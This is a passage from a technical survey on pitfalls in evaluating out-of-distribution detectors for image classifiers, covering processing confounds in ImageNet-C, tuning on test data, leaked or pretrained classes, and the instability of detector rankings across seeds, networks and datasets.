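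The untrained network is more useful for checking a dataset. An AUROC far from 0.5 suggests that low-level statistics separate the two groups of images. The result near 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD is some evidence that the dataset avoids this problem, although an untrained network will not pick up every difference that a trained one could use.

### Detecting corruption from image statistics

Under the shift rule, a detector should respond to blur or noise. *On the Detection of Anomalous or Out-Of-Distribution Data in Vision Models* tests whether a classifier-free score can detect such corruptions in ImageNet-C. The score measures how far an image's first digits deviate from Benford's law. The tests used frosted-glass blur, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5. For the first three types, the median deviation was higher for corrupted images than for clean ones. Gaussian noise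 at severities 1 and 3 produced no increase, although AlexNet's accuracy fell at both levels. A detector built on this score would therefore miss moderate noise that causes classifier errors. The paper reports medians but no AUROCs, so its results don't show how well the score separates individual corrupted images from clean ones. It also includes the caveat that the method may not work for new classes.

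An easily computed statistic of this kind makes a good baseline for shift detection. Anirudh and Thiagarajan, for example, report that AMP separates clean ImageNet photographs from ones with Gaussian blur at severity 5 with an AUROC of 99.07%, compared with 93.36% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Blur reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the smoothness score from *CSI* might also do well on these images. That comparison is needed to tell how much of the 99.07% requires a neural network.

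In a new-class test, the same sensitivity is a confound. If the images to accept are foggy and the new-class images are clear, a detector that responds to fog will rank the two groups the wrong way round. If only the new-class images are foggy, it will look excellent. DART removes this clue by applying the same corruptions to both groups.

### Passing clean images through the same processing

Even a shift test on ImageNet-C can measure differences in file processing instead of the corruptions. The corrupted images were cropped, resized and saved as JPEGs an extra time, while the original validation photographs were not. The Benford's-law study doesn't mention processing its clean images the same way, and first-digit statistics are an established tool for detecting JPEG compression. Some of the gap it found between clean and corrupted images could come from the processing. The rise in deviation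 from severity 1 to severity 5 for frosted-glass blur and contrast is safer evidence, because the files at all severities went through the same steps.

The remedy is to run the program that creates ImageNet-C with the corruption step switched off. This gives the evaluator three versions of every photograph: the original, a processed clean copy and the corrupted copy. Three AUROCs then separate the effects:

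- **Processed clean against original** measures the response to processing alone, and should be near 50%.
- **Corrupted against processed clean** measures the response to the corruption, and belongs in the results table.
- **Corrupted against original** mixes the two.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each version. Processing raises the mean by 0.5, and corruption raises it by another 0.5. The AUROC for a difference $\delta$ between two means is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mixed comparison therefore gives 76%, while the corruption alone gives 64%. If compression lowers a score that noise raises, the mixed comparison instead understates how well the detector recognises noise.

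A literature search found no measurement of this control for detectors on ImageNet-C, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from programs that try to tell AI-generated images from real photographs, where the same problem arises. *Déjà VAE* (2026) matched the sizes of generated images to those of real ones so that detectors could not use size as a shortcut. This required resizing the images and saving them as JPEGs, which might itself harm detection, so the paper included a "processing-only" control with the same resize factor and JPEG settings but without the crop that matched the shapes. For every detector, most of the loss in performance came from the processing, not from removing the shortcut.

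Other results from that field suggest that the effect can be large. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), changing the preprocessing moved the AUROC on images from the generator BigGAN by 0.38. It also reversed the apparent effect of JPEG compression, which raised one detector's overall AUROC from 0.740 to 0.762 when the program first resized every image to 512 pixels, but lowered it from 0.735 to 0.693 when the images kept their original size.

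A detector can also learn this confound in training. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a model trained on JPEG-compressed real photographs and on reconstructions made before that compression. The model learned to tell the two apart by compression artefacts. A detector trained on clean originals and ImageNet-C files could learn the same shortcut, so the processed clean copies should be in its training data as well as in the test.

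## Tuning a detector without learning the test data

A detector can also learn the quirks of a test set if its makers adjust it on OOD images from that set. Most detectors have something to adjust, which may be a single constant such as the number of neighbours $k$ or the percentile at which ReAct caps features. Some detectors fit a weight for each layer of the network or combine several scores, and others train the classifier itself on outlier images.

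### Choosing settings on samples of the test set

ODIN modifies MSP by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax and shifting every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise that probability more for ID images than for OOD ones. For each OOD dataset, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 shift sizes on them, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95, and reported results on the remaining images.

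Lee and colleagues tuned the full version of the Mahalanobis score in much the same way, using logistic regression to find a weight for each layer. Both methods therefore had different settings for each test set. A user who doesn't know where the next out-of-distribution image will come from cannot choose among these settings.

Lee and colleagues also tried tuning without OOD images, using adversarial versions of ID images instead. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet, in percent:

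| ID set | OOD set | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD set | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD set | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 96.7 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

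Lee and colleagues concluded that their method keeps its performance when tuned without OOD images. That is roughly true of the CIFAR-10 network, but on CIFAR-100 the Mahalanobis score loses 14 to 16 points. Even on CIFAR-10, the full version's advantage over the plain formula in detecting SVHN images shrinks from 5.2 points to 1.6. Tuning on adversarial images instead can also mislead, since it left ODIN worse than MSP on SVHN.

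Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, did without outliers of any kind. They fixed $T$ at 1,000, gave all layers equal weight, and chose the shift that most increased the scores of ID validation images. Here $S$ is a score that is higher for more normal images, and $\hat{x}_\varepsilon$ is the shifted image:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_\varepsilon \sum_{x \in \text{ID}} S(\hat{x}_\varepsilon)$$

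For a CIFAR-100 network tested on SVHN, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 89.9% with these settings, compared with 97.2% when tuned on SVHN. ODIN had 85.6% instead of 93.8%. On the resized LSUN images, ODIN did better with these settings than when tuned on the test data, with 93.0% against 85.5%. Tuning on the test data should not lower the score, so the two sets of results must differ in some other way. Hsu and colleagues took the tuned figures from Lee and colleagues' paper, but trained their own networks and searched a different range of shifts. The differences on SVHN are therefore only rough estimates of how much tuning on the test data helped.

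### Testing on a third dataset

ODIN's developers thought the choice of OOD images for tuning was unimportant. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) tested this kind of assumption in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, using three datasets instead of two. Their procedure, OD-test, tunes a detector to separate the ID set from one outlier set, then measures its accuracy on the ID set and a different outlier set. They repeated this for all 308 suitable combinations of seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise.

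The most flexible method was a network trained directly to tell the ID set from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but when the outliers came from a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68% (guessing would get 50%). In general, the most flexible methods lost the most accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger images, but no method averaged more than about 78% on them.

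Measuring accuracy requires a threshold, which OD-test also chooses using the tuning outliers. Suppose all ID images score below 0.3, the tuning outliers score above 0.9, and the threshold is 0.6. If the third dataset's images all score between 0.4 and 0.5, the AUROC is 100%, but the detector accepts every image and its accuracy is 50%. Some of the losses that Shafaei and colleagues found may therefore come from misplaced thresholds rather than poor rankings. A deployed detector would have the same problem.

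OpenOOD v1.5 supplies a separate OOD validation set. Its software tries a range of settings and keeps the one with the best AUROC on that set. Zhang and colleagues require that the validation images show no class from the OOD test sets. For ImageNet-1k, however, the validation images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets, so a detector could still benefit from being tuned on photographs from that source.

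### How much of a fitted gain depends on the dataset

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this benefit directly. They split the ID validation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fitted every detector in two ways:

- The **within** protocol fits it on $A$ and $t_a$, which come from the same datasets as the test images.
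- The **hold-out** protocol fits it on $A$ and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets.

Both protocols test on $B$ and $t_b$, so no detector is tested on an image used to fit it. If $w(t)$ and $h(t)$ are the two AUROCs and $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of OOD datasets, the inflation is the average difference:

$$I = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

Lee and Kang used the five OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet with 11 public backbones, including ResNets, vision transformers and a MobileNet. For CIFAR-100, they used six OOD sets and trained six architectures three times each.

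Their starting point was a score with nothing to tune. They rescaled the features so that ordinary distances became Mahalanobis distances, and computed the squared distance $d_c$ from each image to the mean of every class $c$. Their score, VarRatio, is:

$$s_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c d_c(x)$$

The detector's score is high for images that are far from the nearest class and about equally far from all the others. On average, the detector beat the ten others in the study on both benchmarks, even though Lee and Kang chose the constants for four of those to perform best on the test sets.

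They then fitted progressively more flexible detectors. The simplest has one constant $\alpha$ in the score $\min_c d_c - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c d_c$. Others combine 13 existing scores or read the features directly. The AUROCs, in percent, are averages over backbones and OOD datasets:

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
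|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear combination of 13 scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Small network on 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear function of the features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, the linear function of the features beats VarRatio by 9.8 points under the within protocol, but by only 2.5 points when the OOD dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. The two protocols differ even more in FPR95, which on ImageNet is 5.0% under the within protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol.

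The 2.5-point gain is still real, and the linear function beat VarRatio on all 11 ImageNet backbones. Fitting on OOD images can therefore help with datasets the detector has not seen, but it is a mistake to report the within figure as a measure of that benefit.

### Why sorting the distances reduces the inflation

The inflation depended more on what information the detector received than on how many parameters it had. When Lee and Kang increased the number of parameters in the 13-score detector from 13 to about 540,000, the inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, so ordinary overfitting does not explain these results.

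To show this, they compared unsorted and sorted versions of the same input, the list of distances from an image to every class mean. Suppose an image has distances of 7, 2 and 9 to the classes "dog", "bottle" and "lorry". From the unsorted list, a detector can learn that images near "bottle" usually come from the OOD set. Sorting the list to 2, 7 and 9 hides which class each distance belongs to, so the detector can learn only general patterns, such as being far from every class.

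The unsorted version's inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 for the sorted version, and it was higher for all 17 backbones. But high inflation does not always mean a worse detector. Under the hold-out protocol, the unsorted version was slightly better on ImageNet (90.1% against 88.9%) and worse on CIFAR-100 (76.1% against 80.0%).

Lee and Kang explain the inflation geometrically. A linear detector learns a direction that leads from the ID images toward the OOD images it was fitted on. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the ID mean to the mean of dataset $t$, and $\theta_t$ the angle between it and the average displacement of the other datasets. Holding out dataset $t$ then reduces the separation between the ID and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations, by:

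$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If the displacement has length 2, the within AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 92%. A cosine of 0.9 reduces the separation to 1.8 and the AUROC to 90%, and a cosine of 0.4 reduces them to 0.8 and 71%. On ImageNet, the average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation, although the formula assumes that ID and OOD images have the same covariance.

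Fitting the detector on more OOD datasets helps because their average direction is less specific to any one of them. For the unsorted distances on ImageNet, the inflation fell from 13.7 points with one other dataset to 8.3 with four.

### When tuning one constant is safe

Lee and Kang also chose $\alpha$ in the usual way, on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation. Inflation here is the difference in score between choosing $\alpha$ on that dataset and choosing it on the other test sets. It was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. When they tuned $\alpha$ separately on each test dataset, the inflation was 0.5 and 1.5 points.

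A single constant can hold little information about a dataset, and this one only balances two quantities that do not depend on which class is nearest. The result may not apply to ODIN's two settings or to a constant that affects features directly. The designated dataset is also one of the five ImageNet test sets and one of the six CIFAR-100 test sets. Reporting it separately would remove this small overlap.

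Tuning also improved results very little here. The tuned constant gave 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.13% and 80.84% for VarRatio. A good value for one network may not suit another. The best $\alpha$ was about ten times as large for one ResNet-50 as for another that was trained differently.

Similar inflation could occur on ImageNet-C. A detector tuned on half of the images with Gaussian noise and tested on the other half may have learned to recognise Gaussian noise. An evaluator can instead tune on three corruption families, test on the fourth, and repeat until each family has been the test set. Tuning on the dataset's four extra corruption types is a weaker check, because they resemble the test types. Lee and Kang did not test corruptions, so their figures don't indicate how large the inflation would be on ImageNet-C.

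### Training the classifier on outlier images

Outlier exposure uses OOD images earlier, while training the classifier. Zhang and colleagues compared it with MSP on ordinarily trained networks. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k, and the AUROCs are in percent:

| ID set | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
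| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had by far the best near-OOD result in the study. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny-ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. OpenOOD requires training and test outliers to show different classes, but that evidently does not prevent this advantage.

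On far-OOD images, outlier exposure beats MSP by four to five points for the CIFAR networks, though several methods that use no outliers do better on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200 it does slightly worse than MSP. Zhang and colleagues write that outlier exposure does not seem to help with far-OOD images, which is too strong for the CIFAR networks. MCD, which also trains on outliers, was about three points worse than MSP on both groups of test sets for CIFAR-100.

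OpenOOD has no such results for ImageNet-1k because Zhang and colleagues had difficulty collecting training outliers that do not overlap with the test sets. A fair test would train on outliers from one source and report results separately for each of the others.

### A trained class labelled as new

The opposite mistake is to test a detector on a "new" class that was in its own training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this mistake in a benchmark of scanned documents. The benchmark treated memos as OOD, but the classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector's set of normal examples included them too.

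The detector measures how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. Its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, because it correctly ranked memos as more normal than other ID documents. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and that of the plain Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937. Someone who saw only the 0.326 might have rejected the method, or reversed the sign of the score and reported 0.674.

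Balachandran turned this into a test for leaked classes. It compares two AUROCs computed from the network's features:

- A linear classifier that has seen labelled examples of the supposed OOD class must separate it from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
- The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, neither of which has seen those labels, must stay below 0.65.

If a class is easy to separate using labels but the detector still accepts it, the class may have leaked into the training data. The network would then have learned to recognise the class, making it easy to separate, and the detector would accept it because it is among the normal examples.

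Balachandran checked the test on 20 settings with a deliberate leak and 32 without one, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test detected 18 of the 20 leaks and raised one false alarm. Both misses involved the class "cat". The 52 settings use only four trained networks, so the error rates could differ considerably on other networks. In the original document benchmark, the test detected the leak in only two of five runs when it used the network's ordinary features.

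A more reliable check is to remove the suspected class from the detector's normal examples without retraining the network. In the 20 deliberate leaks, the better detector's AUROC was 0.25 to 0.78 before removal and 0.81 to 1.00 afterwards. The AUROC after removal should not go into a results table, because the network has still been trained on the class.

Balachandran also audited 24 pairs of ID and OOD image datasets. The test flagged one pair, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. This pair contains no leak, but it is difficult because CIFAR-100's narrow classes overlap considerably with CIFAR-10's broad ones. None of the 24 pairs used an ImageNet classifier.

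A dataset can pass this test and still contain known objects. One pair in the audit used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and STL-10 as the OOD set. Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, but the test didn't flag the pair because the two sets' images come from different sources and the detectors could tell them apart.

### Backbones that saw the "new" classes in pretraining

A less obvious overlap can come from pretraining. Many backbones are trained to recognise the classes of the larger ImageNet-21K dataset before their final training on ImageNet-1k. SSB-hard, ImageNet-OOD and several other OOD test sets are drawn from ImageNet-21K, so such a backbone may have been trained on labelled examples of the classes that a detector is supposed to flag as new.

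*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) compares vision transformers with different pretraining. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were clearly the strongest on NINCO and on its simple synthetic images, and with Mahalanobis-type scores they had the lowest FPR on NINCO in the study. CLIP pretraining often improved little on training with ImageNet-1k alone, and with Mahalanobis-type scores it was significantly worse, even at similar classification accuracy.

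Among the ImageNet-21K networks trained with suitable settings, those that had learned the pretraining classes better tended to have a lower FPR on NINCO (Kendall's correlation was −0.72). This may be because knowing the "new" classes helps. But ImageNet-21K also provides more images and finer distinctions between classes, which could improve the features even for classes it does not contain.

People can reasonably disagree about whether the overlap makes a test unfair. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) points out that OOD detection originally meant finding things the network did not know, and that tests often no longer measure this. If a test is meant to predict how a system will handle something it has never seen, results on classes from its pretraining data may be too optimistic.

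The argument for allowing the overlap is that a class is new if the classifier has no label for it. A classifier limited to the 1,000 ImageNet labels will misname a viola even if its backbone was pretrained on thousands of them, so a detector should flag the image. People who deploy classifiers often start from pretrained networks and would get the same benefit. The 2023 paper treats detecting such familiar images as a separate task and reports that success depends on the pretraining method.

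The overlap matters most when a comparison involves different backbones, because one may have been pretrained on the test classes and another not. Detectors on the same backbone share its pretraining, though some may make better use of it. Researchers could measure the effect of the overlap by pretraining two otherwise identical networks, one with the test classes and the other with an equal number of images from other classes in their place.

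## Testing whether a ranking holds for other networks and datasets

A leaderboard usually ranks detectors on one trained network and a few datasets. Changing the mix of corruptions or tuning a detector to one OOD dataset can reverse the ranking. Even with clean images and fair tuning, the order may change with another network or with images of other subjects.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, then tested them on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets without tuning anything on OOD images. The Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 pairs and than ODIN on 12, but no detector beat another on all 16.

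If two detectors were equally good and the pairs were independent, a given one would win at least 12 of 16 pairs only about 4% of the time. But the 16 pairs share three in-distribution datasets, so 12 wins is weaker evidence than that. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on a tenth of the data, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 of the 16 pairs.

They blame the covariance matrix used in the Mahalanobis score. For a ResNet-34's 512 features, this matrix has over 131,000 separate entries, while a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. A simpler distance score without a covariance matrix beat Mahalanobis on ten of the small-data pairs, which fits this explanation. But training on less data also changes the network itself, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

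Two toy datasets of points in a plane show that geometry alone can reverse the ranking of two detectors. One uses MSP on a linear classifier, and the other measures the distance to the nearest training point.

In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from the training points and far from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier with two classes is more confident about points farther from the boundary. In suitable units, its top probability at distance $d$ is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.88 at a distance of 2 and 0.99995 at a distance of 10. MSP therefore has an AUROC of 0%, and the distance score has 100%. In the second dataset, the OOD points lie near the boundary, next to a few stray training points. There, MSP has an AUROC of 100%, and the distance score has 32.5%. Both methods classify the ID test points perfectly in both datasets, so accuracy can't be used to choose between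 the detectors.

### Retraining the same network

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, changed much less. They trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, varying only the random seed. Accuracy hardly moved, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The AUROCs for SVHN, in percent, moved a lot more:

| Detector | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest | Range of ranks among seven detectors |
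|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1–3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 1–5 |
| Energy | 84.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2–6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 4–7 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 76.8 | 14.9 | 50.0 | 1–7 |

Nearest-neighbour distance ranked first with one seed and last with another. Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining preserves the classifier's decisions but rearranges its features, which most affects detectors that measure distances between features. By comparison, drawing a different 10,000 OOD images from the same dataset changed the AUROC by only about one point.

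Implementation and training details also had large effects on AUROC. Three published implementations, all called "ResNet", had similar accuracies, but the maximum logit's AUROC on SVHN was 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1% across the three. On a network trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, MSP had an AUROC of 88.6% and energy had 29.1%.

The gaps between detectors in published rankings are often much smaller. In eight groups of results from the original OpenOOD benchmark, the best detector led the second by 0.1 to 2.5 points. But some rankings are more stable. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy ranked first, the maximum logit second and MSP third with all ten seeds.

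### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) extended the question to ImageNet by testing 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. Some networks were trained on adversarial examples, some on heavily altered images, and others with contrastive learning or newer training schedules. Earlier work had shown that training conditions matter. For example, *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 detectors on classifiers trained with unreliable labels.

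Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers detected OOD images better only up to the accuracy of the original training recipe, 76.19%, although the relation is commonly assumed to hold in general. Below that level, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, which is closer to no relation than to a decline, although AUROC did decline markedly for some detectors as accuracy rose. The networks in the lower range were mostly adversarially trained, so the positive correlation may not hold for less accurate networks trained in the ordinary way.

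An analysis of variance then measured where the differences in AUROC came from. The type of OOD set explained 34% of the variance, and the interaction between network and detector explained 21%, more than either network or detector alone. The interaction is the part of the variance that the averages for each network and each detector don't explain. For example, if detector A gets 90% on one network and 80% on another, while B gets 80% and 90%, both detectors average 85%, and the differences come entirely from the interaction. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

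ReAct and SCALE depended most on the training recipe. Before computing a score such as energy, ReAct caps high feature values and SCALE rescales the features. Both work best, or nearly so, on networks trained with the original recipe, which researchers usually use when developing detectors. Recipes such as MixUp change the feature values that these methods rely on.

SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). The Gram-matrix detector had an average rank of 6.54, with a narrower interval of 5.84 to 7.24. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the original recipe.

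That stability has a price if the aim is to catch classifier errors. These are average AUROCs, in percent:

| Detector | OOD against correctly classified ID images | OOD against misclassified ID images | Misclassified against correctly classified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| Gram matrices | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

The Gram-matrix detector treats right and wrong answers alike, which suits new-class detection but makes it useless for finding errors on ordinary images. Its OOD results may also be partly due to the test sets. Two of the four OOD categories in this average consist of greyscale images of digits and clothing or of synthetic images, and a detector can recognise many of these from simple image statistics.

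Krumpl and colleagues advise users of specially trained networks to prefer detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or to run their own comparison. A smaller experiment with vision transformers supported their main findings, but the detailed results cover only one architecture.

### Predicting which detectors suit a network

In a November 2025 comparison, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied more factors at once. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a fine-tuned vision transformer, using four ID datasets, three training methods and five seeds. They grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by distance in the feature space of CLIP, an image-and-text model. They then used rank tests to find the group of detectors that they could not distinguish from the best.

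On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were usually in the winning group for near datasets. Scores based on class means or on the distance to a decision boundary were more competitive on datasets further from the training data. On the transformer, the winning scores were more often based on the error in reconstructing an image's features from a few main directions of the feature space. The tests did not correct for the number of pairwise comparisons, so we can be more certain that a detector belongs in a winning group than that it should be excluded.

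They then tried to predict the winners without OOD images. Their predictor uses eight measurements of "neural collapse", the tendency of each class's features to gather around their mean, with the means lining up with the classifier's weights. They fitted it on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, for which it recommended about eight of the 22 detectors. The table shows how much worse the best recommended detector was than the best of all 22, measured by AUGRC:

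| OOD datasets | Best single detector for all networks | Random shortlist of the same size | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The prediction cuts the loss by 55 to 80% compared with the best single detector. However, the random shortlists show that more than half of that gain comes from having about eight detectors instead of one, and a user would still have to pick one of the eight. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlist was about as good as a random one, so the method does not yet solve the problem for ImageNet classifiers.

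### Seventeen datasets and three vision-language models

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, July 2026) varied the ID dataset in an audit of zero-shot detectors, which need no classifier trained on the ID classes. A vision-language model such as CLIP turns an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra" into vectors. The cosine similarity $\ell_c$ between the image's vector and the vector for the phrase naming class $c$ serves as a logit.

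They compared seven detectors on 17 ID datasets. MCM uses the same softmax formula as MSP but at a different temperature. GL-MCM adds information from parts of the image, and NegLabel adds words from WordNet that do not name an ID class. Mahalanobis also needs a set of ID images. Here are some of the FPR95s, in percent:

| ID dataset | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
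|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Infographics | 90 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST digits | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
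| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

(The last two rows leave out a texture dataset, because its OOD images included some from the same source.)

Every detector exceeded 80% on at least one dataset. Some of these failures reflect the design of the test. For 12 of the 17 datasets, the OOD images came from a shared collection built for ImageNet, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove classes that also occurred in the ID dataset. Differences in style can also help or hurt. For example, telling satellite images from ordinary photographs does not require recognising any new class.

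The other five ID datasets (ImageNet-1k, a 200-class version of it, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST) kept their official OOD sets. On these datasets, the highest FPR95 is 75% for the maximum logit and 68% for GL-MCM, while each of the other five detectors still exceeds 80% on at least one. The ranking also still reverses between datasets, as MCM beats the maximum logit by 14 points on ImageNet-1k but loses to it by 18 on CIFAR-100.

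The audit compared five of the detectors using three models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core) on 13 datasets or groups of datasets. The best detector also depended on the model in seven of the 13 cases. Few of the 39 combinations of model and dataset were near-ties, since the winner's estimated probability of being best was above 95% in 33 of them.

### What softmax and energy keep

De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to two properties of the similarities. The level, $\max_c \ell_c$, is the image's similarity to its best-matching class. The sharpness, $\max_c \ell_c - \bar\ell$, is how far that similarity exceeds the average, $\bar\ell$.

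MCM takes the largest softmax probability at a temperature $T$:

$$\max_c p_c = \frac{e^{\max_c \ell_c/T}}{\sum_c e^{\ell_c/T}}$$

Like MSP, this score does not change when the same amount is added to every similarity. When the similarities differ by little compared with $T$, replacing $e^u$ by $1+u$ gives, for $K$ classes:

$$\max_c p_c \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\Big(\max_c \ell_c - \bar\ell\Big)$$

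MCM therefore keeps the sharpness and loses the level. The energy score is the negative of a logarithm that does nearly the opposite:

$$\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c} \approx \log K + \bar\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$$

The variance term is tiny for cosine similarities, so energy keeps little more than the average level. Three made-up images with three classes show the difference, with $T=1$:

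| Similarities | Maximum logit | MCM probability | Logarithm in the energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.360 | 1.320 |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.360 | 1.220 |
| 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.333 | 1.319 |

The first image matches every class better than the second does, but MCM cannot separate them. Energy barely separates the first image from the third, even though the third matches all classes equally well.

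On ImageNet-1k, one of the 1,000 class names tends to match an ID photograph much better than the rest, which favours MCM. On the bird dataset, the maximum logit separates ID from OOD images almost completely, with an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. No class name stands out for satellite images, even in-distribution ones, so MCM accepts 98% of the OOD images.

The approximations depend on the temperature. MSP differs from MCM only in using the model's own, much lower temperature, yet its FPR95 on birds is 77%. An ordinary classifier's logits also span a wide range, so the largest ones dominate its energy score. The poor results for energy in this audit therefore do not apply to a ResNet-50.

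To test the explanation, De la Jara and colleagues built a guard that restores the information a detector discards. It converts the detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among 1,000 ID images, then scores the image by the most abnormal of the three. On the five datasets with official OOD sets, this lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Adding entropy or random noise instead made MCM worse, which supports the explanation.

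The guard has the same weakness as the detectors it repairs. It was developed with CLIP on samples from those five datasets. With its settings unchanged, it improved MCM's average on the other two models but made MCM worse on five of the ten combinations of model and dataset.

### Worst-case results and paired comparisons

A detector can have a low mean FPR95 and still do poorly on a particular ID dataset. In the audit's table, Mahalanobis has the lowest mean, 34.9%, but accepts 96% of OOD images when ImageNet-1k is the ID dataset. NegLabel's mean is slightly higher, but its worst FPR95 is lower, at 89%.

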